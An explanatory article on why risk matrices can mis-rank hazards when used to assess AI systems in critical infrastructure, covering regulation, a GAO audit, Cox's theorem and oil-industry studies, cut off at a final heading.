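# The shortcomings of risk matrices for assessing AI in critical infrastructure

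## What is a risk matrix, and who uses it to judge AI in critical infrastructure?

A risk matrix is a grid for rating hazards. One side lists categories of likelihood, the other lists categories of severity, and the cell where the two meet gives a rating, usually a number or a colour. A team comparing a software fault with a flooded substation puts each in a cell and compares the ratings to see which needs attention first. Safety engineers, hospital managers and security analysts have used risk matrices for decades, and some now use them to rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

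Safety engineers define risk by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. A risk matrix needs the narrower safety definition, though specialists still disagree about what "probability" means in that definition and how to combine it with severity.

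Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives water supply, energy generation and food production as examples in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency. They include energy, health care and transport, which all already use AI. Grid operators forecast demand and wind output with machine-learning models. Hospitals run software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans or warns that a patient may be developing sepsis. Transport uses include driverless taxis, adaptive traffic signals and cameras that look for defects in railway track. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short paper from the US National Institute of Standards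 and Technology (NIST), lists further uses that are on the way, such as AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and models that predict whether a system will stay stable.

### A five-by-five matrix

Many matrices describe their categories only in words, such as "unlikely" or "major". The one below defines each rank by a tenfold range of numbers, which makes it easier to see what the grid does. A value exactly on a boundary goes into the higher rank.

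| Rank | Likelihood (probability per year) | Severity (loss if it happens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00001–0.0001 | €10,000–100,000 |
| 2 | 0.0001–0.001 | €100,000–1 million |
| 3 | 0.001–0.01 | €1–10 million |
| 4 | 0.01–0.1 | €10–100 million |
| 5 | 0.1–1 | €100 million–1 billion |

The score of a hazard is its likelihood rank times its severity rank:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
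| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likelihood 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Likelihood 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The 25 cells hold only 14 different scores. Organisations usually colour the cells green, yellow or red and give each colour an instruction ("accept", "reduce if practical", "stop"). They draw the boundaries between colours in different places, depending on how much risk they will tolerate.

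The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how an AI hazard is placed on a risk matrix. Suppose a regional grid operator relies on an AI model to forecast evening demand. The hazard is that the model forecasts far too little demand during an unusual cold spell, so the operator buys too little reserve power and has to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

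1. *Likelihood.* The operator's engineers think such a failure would happen about once in 50 years. That is a probability of about 0.02 per year, which falls between 0.01 and 0.1, so the likelihood rank is 4.
2. *Severity.* They expect 200,000 customers to lose power for three hours. At an average of 1.5 kilowatts each, that makes 900 megawatt-hours of undelivered electricity. If each undelivered megawatt-hour costs society €10,000, the loss is €9 million, and the severity rank is 3.
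3. *Score.* 4 × 3 = 12.

The score is somewhat sensitive to the length of the outage. If the outage lasted twenty minutes longer, the loss would reach €10 million, which is severity rank 4, and the score would jump to 16.

The ranks form an ordinal scale, which means their numbers give only an order. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but the ranks alone don't show how much worse. The bands in this matrix show that the loss is about a hundred times larger, although the rank only doubles. The score is the product of two ranks, but adding or multiplying ordinal numbers has no defined meaning.

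Expected loss is the measure that does have a defined meaning. It is the probability of each outcome times its loss, summed over the outcomes:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

For the forecasting failure, the expected loss is 0.02 × €9 million = €180,000 a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 0.0005 probability each year of causing a much wider blackout that costs €300 million. That outcome adds €150,000, raising the expected loss to €330,000 a year. The engineers can't combine the two outcomes in the matrix because each cell holds only one likelihood and one severity. They would have to enter the wide blackout as a separate hazard, with likelihood 2, severity 5 and a score of 10.

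Expected loss is in euros, so a manager can compare it with the price of a remedy. If a second, independent forecast cost €50,000 a year and halved the probability of the three-hour outage, it would save €90,000 a year on average and be worth buying. A score of 12 has no unit, so a manager can't compare it with a price but can use it to rank the hazard against others. The engineers also don't need to defend 0.02 as a precise figure when they use the score, since any value from 0.01 up to 0.1 would have put the hazard in the same row.

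### Where matrices came from

The practice grew out of American military engineering. In the 1960s, the US Air Force pushed contractors on its missile programmes to look for hazards before they caused accidents, and in 1969 the Department of Defense issued a standard for doing so, MIL-STD-882. Later revisions added the matrix. In the 2012 revision, 882E, engineers assign each hazard one of four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and one of six probability levels, from eliminated to frequent. Each combination has a risk level of low, medium, serious or high, which determines how senior an official has to accept the risk before the programme continues.

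Civilian industry adopted the matrix through its own standards. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronics, includes one as an example, and railways, device makers and oil companies drew up versions with their own categories. None of the general standards makes the matrix compulsory. ISO 31000 describes a process (identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them, keep monitoring) but does not prescribe a technique. Its companion, IEC 31010, lists several dozen techniques, including the "consequence/likelihood matrix". ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI and also lets organisations choose how they rate a risk.

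Risk matrices spread more because they are convenient than because any rule required them. People who know a plant can fill one in during an afternoon without failure statistics, which seldom exist for new equipment. The matrix also puts different kinds of hazards on one page. The military practice of using a risk's rating to decide who must sign for it suits any large organisation, because it settles who may approve what.

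### Matrices in current AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists risk matrices among the methods for analysing AI risk. According to the report, some AI developers put basic matrices in their "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which set out how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Its example is the chip maker NVIDIA, which gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. As at the Pentagon, the level of risk determines who makes the decision. A score of 4 requires approval from the head of a business unit, and a 5 goes to an independent committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context from low to very high.

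Most of the other frameworks work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, define tiers by what a model can do, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and attach safeguards to each tier without rating likelihood separately. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks seldom contain explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those in aviation and nuclear power. All of this concerns the companies that build general-purpose models. It is good evidence that risk matrices are still used in AI work, but much weaker evidence of how a water company assesses risk when it buys one of those models.

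A more detailed example is *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a procedure for assessing AI agents, meaning systems in which a language model carries out tasks by itself with tools such as email, a database or a command line. It adapts NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which US agencies use for ordinary information systems. The assessor first asks the system's owner how much harm would follow if each asset leaked, became corrupted or stopped working, and rates the impact low, moderate or high. The assessor then draws a tree of the ways each harm could happen and rates the likelihood of every branch on the same scale. The rating depends on the attacker's skill and the existing defences if the branch is an attack, and on how often the model is likely to make the error unprompted if it is an accident. If a harm requires several things to go wrong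 together, it gets the likelihood rating of the least likely one. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating from very low to very high.

The team applied this to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, used by a single software developer who runs a booking service. They rated the risk of a customer records leak as very high, with a score of 9. Cutting the agent's command line off from the network left the score at 9, because the agent could still send data out by other routes. Restricting whom it could email and cleaning its outgoing messages lowered the score to 3, or moderate. The team also gave a score of 6 to a harm that involved no attacker, a careless database update that corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowered that score to 3.

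The matrix works reasonably well here for comparing a few possible fixes to one system, with the reasoning laid out so that someone else can dispute a rating. The ratings are expert judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, and they deliberately kept the scales coarse to avoid suggesting more precision than they had. They leave calibrating the likelihoods against attack tests or operating logs to future work. A one-person booking business is also very different from a control room, though an agent in either place could make the same kind of careless update.

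### What official rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main binding law on AI in critical infrastructure. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act contains no scale, formula or matrix. Providers of "high-risk" systems must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, but they may choose how to express the result.

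Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in July 2026 because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were running late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft remain largely outside the Act, under their own sector laws, which are to adopt matching requirements later.

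The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and legislators expressly excluded AI that only improves performance or efficiency. The demand-forecasting model in the example above probably has no safety function, since its purpose is to plan purchases. It could still count as a safety component under the other half of the definition, which covers components whose failure endangers people or property. An operator will therefore have to consider the consequences of failure before it knows whether the Act requires a risk assessment.

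A European standard is supposed to supply the method. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, released a draft for comment in May 2026, numbered prEN 18228 and available as iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The draft repeats the Act's two-part definition of risk and adds that "severity" need not be a number. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels, so each company draws its own line between green and red. Harm is defined as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only where it can lead to one of those, and risks to the organisation itself are excluded. A matrix that measures severity in euros, like the one above, would therefore not be enough by itself, because the €9 million outage would have to be judged by its effects on people,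 such as those on home ventilators or in unheated flats.

The draft may still change. In Germany, where DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the national edition, the public could comment until 11 November 2026, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The European Commission then has to review the text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that passes this review and is referenced in the EU's Official Journal carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a company following it complies with the Act. If the dates hold, the Commission will have about eight months after publication to complete its review before the Annex III duties start.

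American guidance is voluntary and at an earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a "profile" of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, a version of its general advice for operators of systems such as power plants and pipelines. In the concept note, Sheh and Stanley call for systems that behave predictably, fail safely and degrade gracefully, and they promise practical and measurable steps. They give no method for rating risks, by matrix or otherwise, and invite operators to send in their use cases and points of confusion.

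### Seventeen assessments without a rating

US agencies have had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure largely without a prescribed method. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the lead agency for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks of AI there. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO then checked each assessment against six activities it had drawn from federal guidance.

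| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
| --- | --- |
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partially |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | none fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully |
| Match those measures to risks | none fully |

The agencies described what AI was doing in their sectors, and nearly all listed safeguards. Most also described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one of the 17 assessments gave likelihoods. Without likelihoods, nobody could state a level of risk, which GAO defines by both the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. This also weakened the last activity, because agencies that had not worked out which risks were large could not properly match safeguards to them.

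Several circumstances partly excuse the shortcomings GAO found. Ninety days is short, and the template Homeland Security supplied did not cover all six activities. A revised template from August 2024 still did not fully address likelihood. The audit also concerns whole sectors, and rating "AI in energy" is much harder than rating one forecasting model at one company. GAO did not name the sectors behind its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether those with long experience of risk analysis did better.

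GAO recommended that Homeland Security promptly update its guidance, and the department agreed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and in March 2025 he ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy. The department says no sector assessments can go ahead until that review is finished. As of July 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

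The agencies behind these 17 assessments listed their concerns and safeguards but had no way to rank either. A risk matrix should be compared with those lists here, not with a good quantitative model, which is the standard critics usually apply and one the matrix falls well short of. Even a crude matrix would have required each agency to state a likelihood, and a reviewer could then have asked for its basis. It would not have made the likelihoods reliable. An agency that could not estimate how often an AI system will fail might have entered a likelihood of 3 in every row, which would have looked more rigorous than leaving the likelihoods out.

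## How does a risk matrix hide differences between risks and reverse their order?

A risk matrix can give the same score to two risks of very different size, and it can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger. Both faults come from the grid and its arithmetic, so they can occur even when a team has sound figures for every hazard.

### A hundredfold range in one cell

Suppose a utility runs two AI systems, one that controls pumps and one that balances electrical load. Its engineers rate a serious fault in each on the five-by-five matrix above. (The figures are again invented.)

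| | Pump control | Load balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability per year | 0.0011 | 0.009 |
| Loss if it happens | €11 million | €95 million |
| Likelihood and severity ranks | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Score | 12 | 12 |
| Expected loss per year | €12,100 | €855,000 |

The load-balancing risk is about 70 times the pump-control risk, yet the two share a cell. Giving the same rating to risks that differ greatly in size is called range compression. Each side of the cell covers a factor of ten, so the cell covers a factor of 100, from €10,000 to €1 million a year. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the same figure for any matrix with tenfold bands and calls the matrix a coarse tool for that reason. The range widens if the team records only the score. A score of 4 can come from 2 × 2, 1 × 4 or 4 × 1, and those cells together cover risks from €10 to €10,000 a year.

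Compression matters most when the utility decides what to spend. Suppose a backup costing €50,000 a year would halve the probability of either fault. It would prevent average losses of €427,500 a year for load balancing but only €6,050 for pump control, yet a manager who sees only that both faults score 12 has no reason to treat the systems differently. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the paper behind much of the later criticism, that organisations cannot allocate money effectively from the categories alone. The score can also hide improvement. If engineers brought the load-balancing fault down to the level of the pump-control fault, its expected loss would fall by more than 98% but its score would still be 12.

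Tenfold bands limit the compression, but many matrices have no such limit because their highest severity category is open-ended. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a 2013 Society of Petroleum Engineers paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, discusses a drilling matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. The matrix gives a $20 million loss the same severity rating as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

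Cox also estimated how often someone can tell from a matrix which of two hazards is larger. They can be certain only if every risk with one rating exceeds every risk with the other. He found that, in typical matrices, this is true for only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%.

A two-by-two grid shows why the fraction is so small. In this example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, and hazards are spread evenly over the grid. Risk, the product of the two, is at most 0.25 in the low-low cell and at least 0.25 in the high-high cell, so a comparison between those cells is always correct. Risks in the two mixed cells range from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both. Only one random pair in eight (2 × ¼ × ¼) has one hazard in the low-low cell and the other in the high-high cell. For the other pairs, the ratings leave the order uncertain.

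### Multiplying ranks

Rank reversal occurs when a matrix rates a smaller risk above a larger one. On the five-by-five matrix, a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. Its expected loss is between €100 and €10,000 a year, with a typical value of €1,000 (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale). A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores only 5, but its expected loss is between €1,000 and €100,000 a year, with a typical value of €10,000. A team addressing hazards in order of score would start with the smaller risk.

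The cause is the multiplication. Each step up in rank multiplies the underlying probability or loss by ten, so the ranks are in effect rounded logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log (probability × loss) = log (probability) + log (loss)

A team that wants its score to follow expected loss should therefore add the ranks. On this matrix, the typical expected loss in euros is 10 to the power of (likelihood rank + severity rank − 2). All cells with the same sum have the same range of expected loss, but their products differ:

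| Likelihood | Severity | Sum | Product | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | €1,000–100,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | €1,000–100,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | €1,000–100,000 |

For a given sum, the product of two ranks is largest when they are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Multiplying therefore gives rare catastrophes lower scores than risks whose ranks have the same sum but are closer together. It lowers the scores of frequent small losses just as much, but an organisation is likely to notice those anyway. In the forecasting failure described earlier, the three-hour outage scored 12 and the wide blackout 10, although both pairs of ranks add up to 7 and the expected losses are close, at €180,000 and €150,000 a year.

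Official risk matrices combine likelihood and severity in different ways. The International Maritime Organization's matrix, which the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, adds a frequency index to a severity index because the sum can represent the logarithm of the risk. The UK Civil Aviation Authority appears to multiply the two scores. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes guidance for safety managers, objects that the Authority's numbers imply a "remote" and "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. A US Army matrix weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6, and Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, could find no explanation for the weights.

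Adding the ranks is right only because of how this particular matrix defines its bands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) draws on S. S. Stevens's classification of scales by the arithmetic they allow. Ordinal scales allow none, while differences are meaningful on an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, and ratios are meaningful on a ratio scale, such as weight. Probability and money are on ratio scales, so multiplying them makes sense, but this no longer holds once a team replaces them with ranks. Equal tenfold bands make some arithmetic valid again, because each step in rank then represents the same step in the logarithm. If the bands had equal widths instead (0–0.2, 0.2–0.4 and so on), the product of the ranks would follow expected loss better than the sum. If the categories are only words, neither adding nor multiplying is justified.

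Even with the right arithmetic, a grid puts some pairs of risks near its boundaries in the wrong order. For example, one hazard might have a probability of 0.0099 and a loss of €9.9 million, and another a probability of 0.011 and a loss of €1.1 million. The first ranks 3 for probability and 3 for loss, and its expected loss is about €98,000. The second ranks 4 and 3, so it rates higher whether the team adds or multiplies the ranks, but its expected loss is only €12,100.

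Still, tenfold bands with added ranks can separate many more pairs than Cox's figure suggests. The ranges of two cells don't overlap if their rank sums differ by at least 2, which would be true of about 61% of pairs if hazards were spread evenly across all 25 cells. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, likewise argues that logarithmic axes distinguish hazards of very different sizes better than linear ones do. But real hazards are probably not spread evenly, because operators seldom tolerate hazards that are both frequent and catastrophic, and seldom list those that are both rare and trivial. If hazards were spread evenly across only the cells whose ranks sum to 5, 6 or 7, the share of pairs with separate ranges would drop to about 19%.

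### What a consistent colouring requires

Many organisations act on the colour of a cell and ignore the number. Cox therefore asked which colourings could agree with the underlying risks, taking risk to be probability times consequence. He proposed three axioms:

1. *Weak consistency.* Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. *Betweenness.* A small rise in probability and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red. It has to pass through an intermediate colour first.
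3. *Consistent colouring.* Risks of equal size get the same colour.

No grid can fully satisfy the third axiom. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post that goes through the proofs, explains that if risk is probability times consequence, points of equal risk form a curve that falls from left to right. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve must cut across cells. Cox therefore applied the axiom only to red and green cells and allowed inconsistencies in yellow cells.

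Under weak consistency, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. For example, suppose a three-by-three grid has both axes divided into thirds, with the cell for low probability and high severity coloured green and the cell directly above it coloured red. A hazard with probability 0.32 and severity 0.99 has a risk of 0.32 and falls in the green cell, while one with probability 0.34 and severity 0.67 has a risk of only 0.23 and falls in the red cell. This breaks weak consistency. Because red and green cells can't share an edge, any consistent grid needs at least three colours.

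Red also cannot appear in the lowest row or the leftmost column. For example, a hazard in the leftmost column could have a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.01, for a risk of 0.009. That is smaller than some risks in the green bottom-left cell, such as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Putting the three axioms together, Cox proved that the whole lowest row and leftmost column must be green and that the next row and column cannot contain red. For a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours, this leaves only one possible colouring. The four-by-four version is:

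| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood 4 | green | yellow | red | red |
| Likelihood 3 | green | yellow | red | red |
| Likelihood 2 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Likelihood 1 | green | green | green | green |

A five-by-five grid has two possible colourings, according to Krisper.

Under Cox's theorem, every hazard in the bottom row, the lowest likelihood category, is green, including a power station accident, however many people it could kill. The hazard is green because the lowest probability band starts at zero, not because it is harmless. The cell for rare catastrophes therefore also contains risks close to zero, and colouring it red or yellow would break one of the axioms.

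The restriction goes away if no band reaches zero, as in the five-by-five matrix with tenfold bands. If a team coloured that matrix by the sum of the ranks, with green up to 5, yellow for 6 and red from 7, every green risk would be below €10,000 a year and every red risk at or above it, which satisfies weak consistency. Colouring by the product of the ranks can violate weak consistency. If scores up to 5 are green and scores from 10 are red, a hazard with a probability of 0.00009 and a loss of €900 million would be green at €81,000 a year, while one with a probability of 0.011 and a loss of €1.1 million would be red at €12,100 a year.

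### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

Thomas and colleagues checked whether published matrices avoid these faults. They searched the Society of Petroleum Engineers' database and found 407 papers from 2000 onward that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 both recommended the matrix as a best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a yellow cell could hold an outcome with a larger expected loss than the outcomes in the red cells. The examples come from people who favour the method, so careless use is unlikely to explain the faults. The examples do not show how often a faulty matrix led to a bad decision, because that would require records of what the companies did next.

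The team then took one drilling example and varied choices that should make no difference. The hazard was a loss of drilling fluid, which could have three outcomes. Each matrix axis had six ranks. Most of the 30 papers gave worse categories higher numbers (ascending scores), but five gave them lower numbers (descending scores), so in those five the smallest product marked the highest priority.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Ascending score | Descending score |
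| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Renumbering the categories moved the blowout from last place to first, although the probabilities and losses stayed the same. The team's mid-range losses ($3 million, $12.5 million and an assumed $50 million) give expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the blowout belongs first. The descending scores put it there more or less by luck. Adding the ranks would have given the same order of risks whichever way the categories were numbered, because reversing a scale only reverses the order of the sums. But it would not have put the blowout first, because this matrix has uneven bands and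 an open-ended top category.

Next, Thomas and colleagues moved the category limits. They fixed the limit of the lowest category and made each later limit *n* times the one before. With descending scores, the blowout ranked last when *n* on the loss axis was 3.0, second at 3.2 and first at 3.4. With ascending scores, the ranking was stable on that axis but not on the probability axis, where raising *n* from 2.15 to 2.25 moved severe fluid losses ahead of well-control problems into first place. No standard requires either value, so a company could redraw the matrix and change its priorities without noticing.

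The third test by Thomas and colleagues used the "lie factor", which Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, devised to measure distortion in charts. They divided the proportional change in the underlying value by the proportional change in the score. On the drilling matrix, moving from loss category 3 to category 4 raises the mid-range loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises by 33%. The lie factor is 380 ÷ 33, or about 11.4. Nine of the 30 papers gave enough figures for the calculation, and all nine had an average factor above 1 on at least one axis. The highest was 5,935, for a probability axis.

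A high lie factor is weaker evidence than the reversals, because any logarithmic scale compresses large differences on purpose, and readers of earthquake magnitudes cope with that. Thomas and colleagues make the more serious complaint that the distortion varies within a matrix. On the five-by-five matrix above, the lie factor for severity is 9 between ranks 1 and 2 but 36 between ranks 4 and 5, because the loss rises tenfold each time while the proportional change in rank gets smaller. A reader who takes severity 5 to be a quarter worse than severity 4 therefore makes the biggest error at the top of the scale, where losses are greatest.

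### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

In Cox's fuel-spill example, a risk matrix gives the lower rating to the machine that leaks more than five times as much fuel. Krisper retells the example using the matrix in MIL-STD-882C, an older version of the Pentagon's system-safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. But the severity category depends on the size of a single spill, so the one-ounce leak is "negligible" and gets a medium rating, while the ten-pound leak is at least "marginal" and gets a high one.

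In this pair, the more frequent event is the milder one. When a whole list of hazards follows that pattern, probability and severity are negatively correlated, and Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than a coin toss. His case uses the two-by-two grid split at 0.5. A hazard is low if both its values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. Now suppose every hazard lies on a straight line:

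probability = 0.75 − consequence

| Consequence | Probability | Rating | Actual risk (probability × consequence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

Every hazard rated low has a larger risk than every hazard rated medium. Low hazards have a consequence between 0.25 and 0.5, which puts their risk between 0.125 and about 0.141. Medium hazards fall outside that interval, where either their probability or their consequence is small enough to bring the risk below 0.125. No hazard reaches the high cell. If hazards are spread evenly along the line, 4 pairs in 9 have one low and one medium hazard, and the matrix ranks all of these wrongly. The remaining pairs are ties. A manager who follows the matrix and breaks ties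 by tossing a coin would pick the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a manager who tosses a coin for every pair. Cox described matrices in such conditions as "worse than useless".

Likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because organisations put most effort into making the worst events rare. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, notes that the least likely terrorist attacks often have the largest impact. The risks of AI in infrastructure may well follow a similar pattern. For example, a demand forecast might be slightly wrong every evening and badly wrong once in decades.

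A negative correlation does not always reverse the order, because the outcome also depends on the shape of the relationship and on where the bands lie. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the effect in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies mainly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996 and assigned severities by judgement, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but the matrix still put the observed risks in the right order. Epstein–Barr virus, which was rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, more than any infection rated low. Range compression did occur, since the low ratings covered risks from 0.003 to 3.

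The researchers got a reversal only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated low had a risk of 10 on the same curve. This makes a reversal plausible for hazards of this kind but does not show that it occurs among them. Each frequency band covered a tenfold range, whereas Cox divided the scale evenly, which may be one reason the real data showed no reversal.

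### Is a matrix safe for screening?

Many practitioners accept these results but reply that they never meant the matrix to rank risks precisely. Julian Talbot (2018) defends the method while listing its limits, and values the discussion it prompts, sometimes more than the rating. When Bratvold presented the oil-industry findings, audience members said that matrices were good for communication, as Oil IT Journal reported in *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold replied that they lead to "the wrong conversation". Even so, he, Thomas and Bickel acknowledge in their paper that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people talking about risks will help. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using the matrix for an early, coarse sift, then analysing the highest-rated risks more closely.

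Screening hazards is a less demanding use of a matrix than ranking them, but screening mistakes can be worse. A hazard ranked third when it should be first is still on the team's list, while one that the team wrongly screens out may never be reviewed again.

How safely a team can drop the low-rated hazards depends on how probability and severity are related. The matrix works well when they rise together. If the two are equal for every hazard on the two-by-two grid, every low hazard has a risk below 0.25 and every high hazard has a risk above it, so the team can safely drop the low ones. When probability and severity are unrelated, high hazards still have larger risks than low ones, but a medium hazard can have a smaller risk than a low one or a larger risk than a high one. When hazards lie on Cox's line, the team would drop all the largest risks and work on the rest.

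The size of the possible mistake also depends on the matrix's design. On the five-by-five matrix, a team that drops every hazard whose ranks sum to 5 or less knows that each has an expected loss below €10,000 a year. This is true whatever the correlation, as long as the ranks are correct. The smallest risk the team keeps could be €1,000, so the worst possible mistake is about tenfold. A team that drops every hazard whose ranks have a product of 5 or less could drop a risk of almost €100,000 and keep one of little more than €100, a thousandfold mistake. On a linear grid whose bands start at zero, the mistake has no upper limit, because the team could keep hazards with almost no risk.

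A team can also undermine a sound screen by splitting one hazard into several, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". The forecasting failure, with a probability of 0.02 a year and a severity rank of 3, scores 12. If the engineers instead listed four separate causes, each with a probability of 0.005, each would score 9, but the total risk would be unchanged. The ministry advises against relying on a matrix alone for complex or high-consequence issues, which would include many uses of AI in critical infrastructure. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend a quick check, before trusting the colours, of whether the more severe hazards on the list are also the rarer ones.

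### Is expected loss the right standard?

Nearly all these criticisms are based on comparing the matrix with expected loss, a standard people can reasonably reject. Two hazards may each have an expected loss of €90,000 a year, one from a 0.9 probability of losing €100,000 and the other from a 0.0001 probability of losing €900 million. A small utility could pay for the first out of its maintenance budget every year, but a €900 million loss would bankrupt it. The five-by-five matrix doesn't distinguish the two hazards either, since it gives both a score of 10.

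Wall argues that a risk depends on how much someone minds each outcome, as well as on the outcomes and their probabilities. In his example, a model simulates what earthquakes will cost an organisation over 20 years. A manager who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, but would not if that threshold were above about 27.8 units. Rozell also mentions critics who consider probabilities and expected values too narrow a description of risk. The same objection applies to the fuel spills. The 52.5 pounds are worse than the ten only if harm grows in proportion to the total weight spilled, but a single large spill might reach a river that a slow drip would not.

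Measuring risk by something other than expected loss would change which pairs count as reversed, but it would not fix the problem. Under any smooth measure of risk that rises with both probability and severity, lines of equal risk slope downwards, so they cannot follow the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. An operator that gives catastrophes more weight than expected loss does would have a stronger reason not to multiply ranks, because multiplication rates rare catastrophes too low even when risk is measured by expected loss.

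## What does a risk matrix miss about linked failures and extreme losses?

A risk matrix rates hazards one at a time and has no rule for adding them up. IEC 31010 lists this among the method's limitations, noting that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one (quoted in Vatanpour et al.). Suppose a utility has 30 minor hazards, each with a 0.02 probability per year of causing a €500,000 loss. Each scores 8 on the five-by-five matrix, below the 12 of the three-hour outage in the forecasting example. But together they have an expected loss of €300,000 a year, compared with €180,000 for the outage.

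A team can add expected losses like this whether or not the hazards are linked, but the total doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. An average of €300,000 a year could mean small losses every year or one ruinous year in a century, depending on whether the hazards tend to occur together.

### One hundred hospitals

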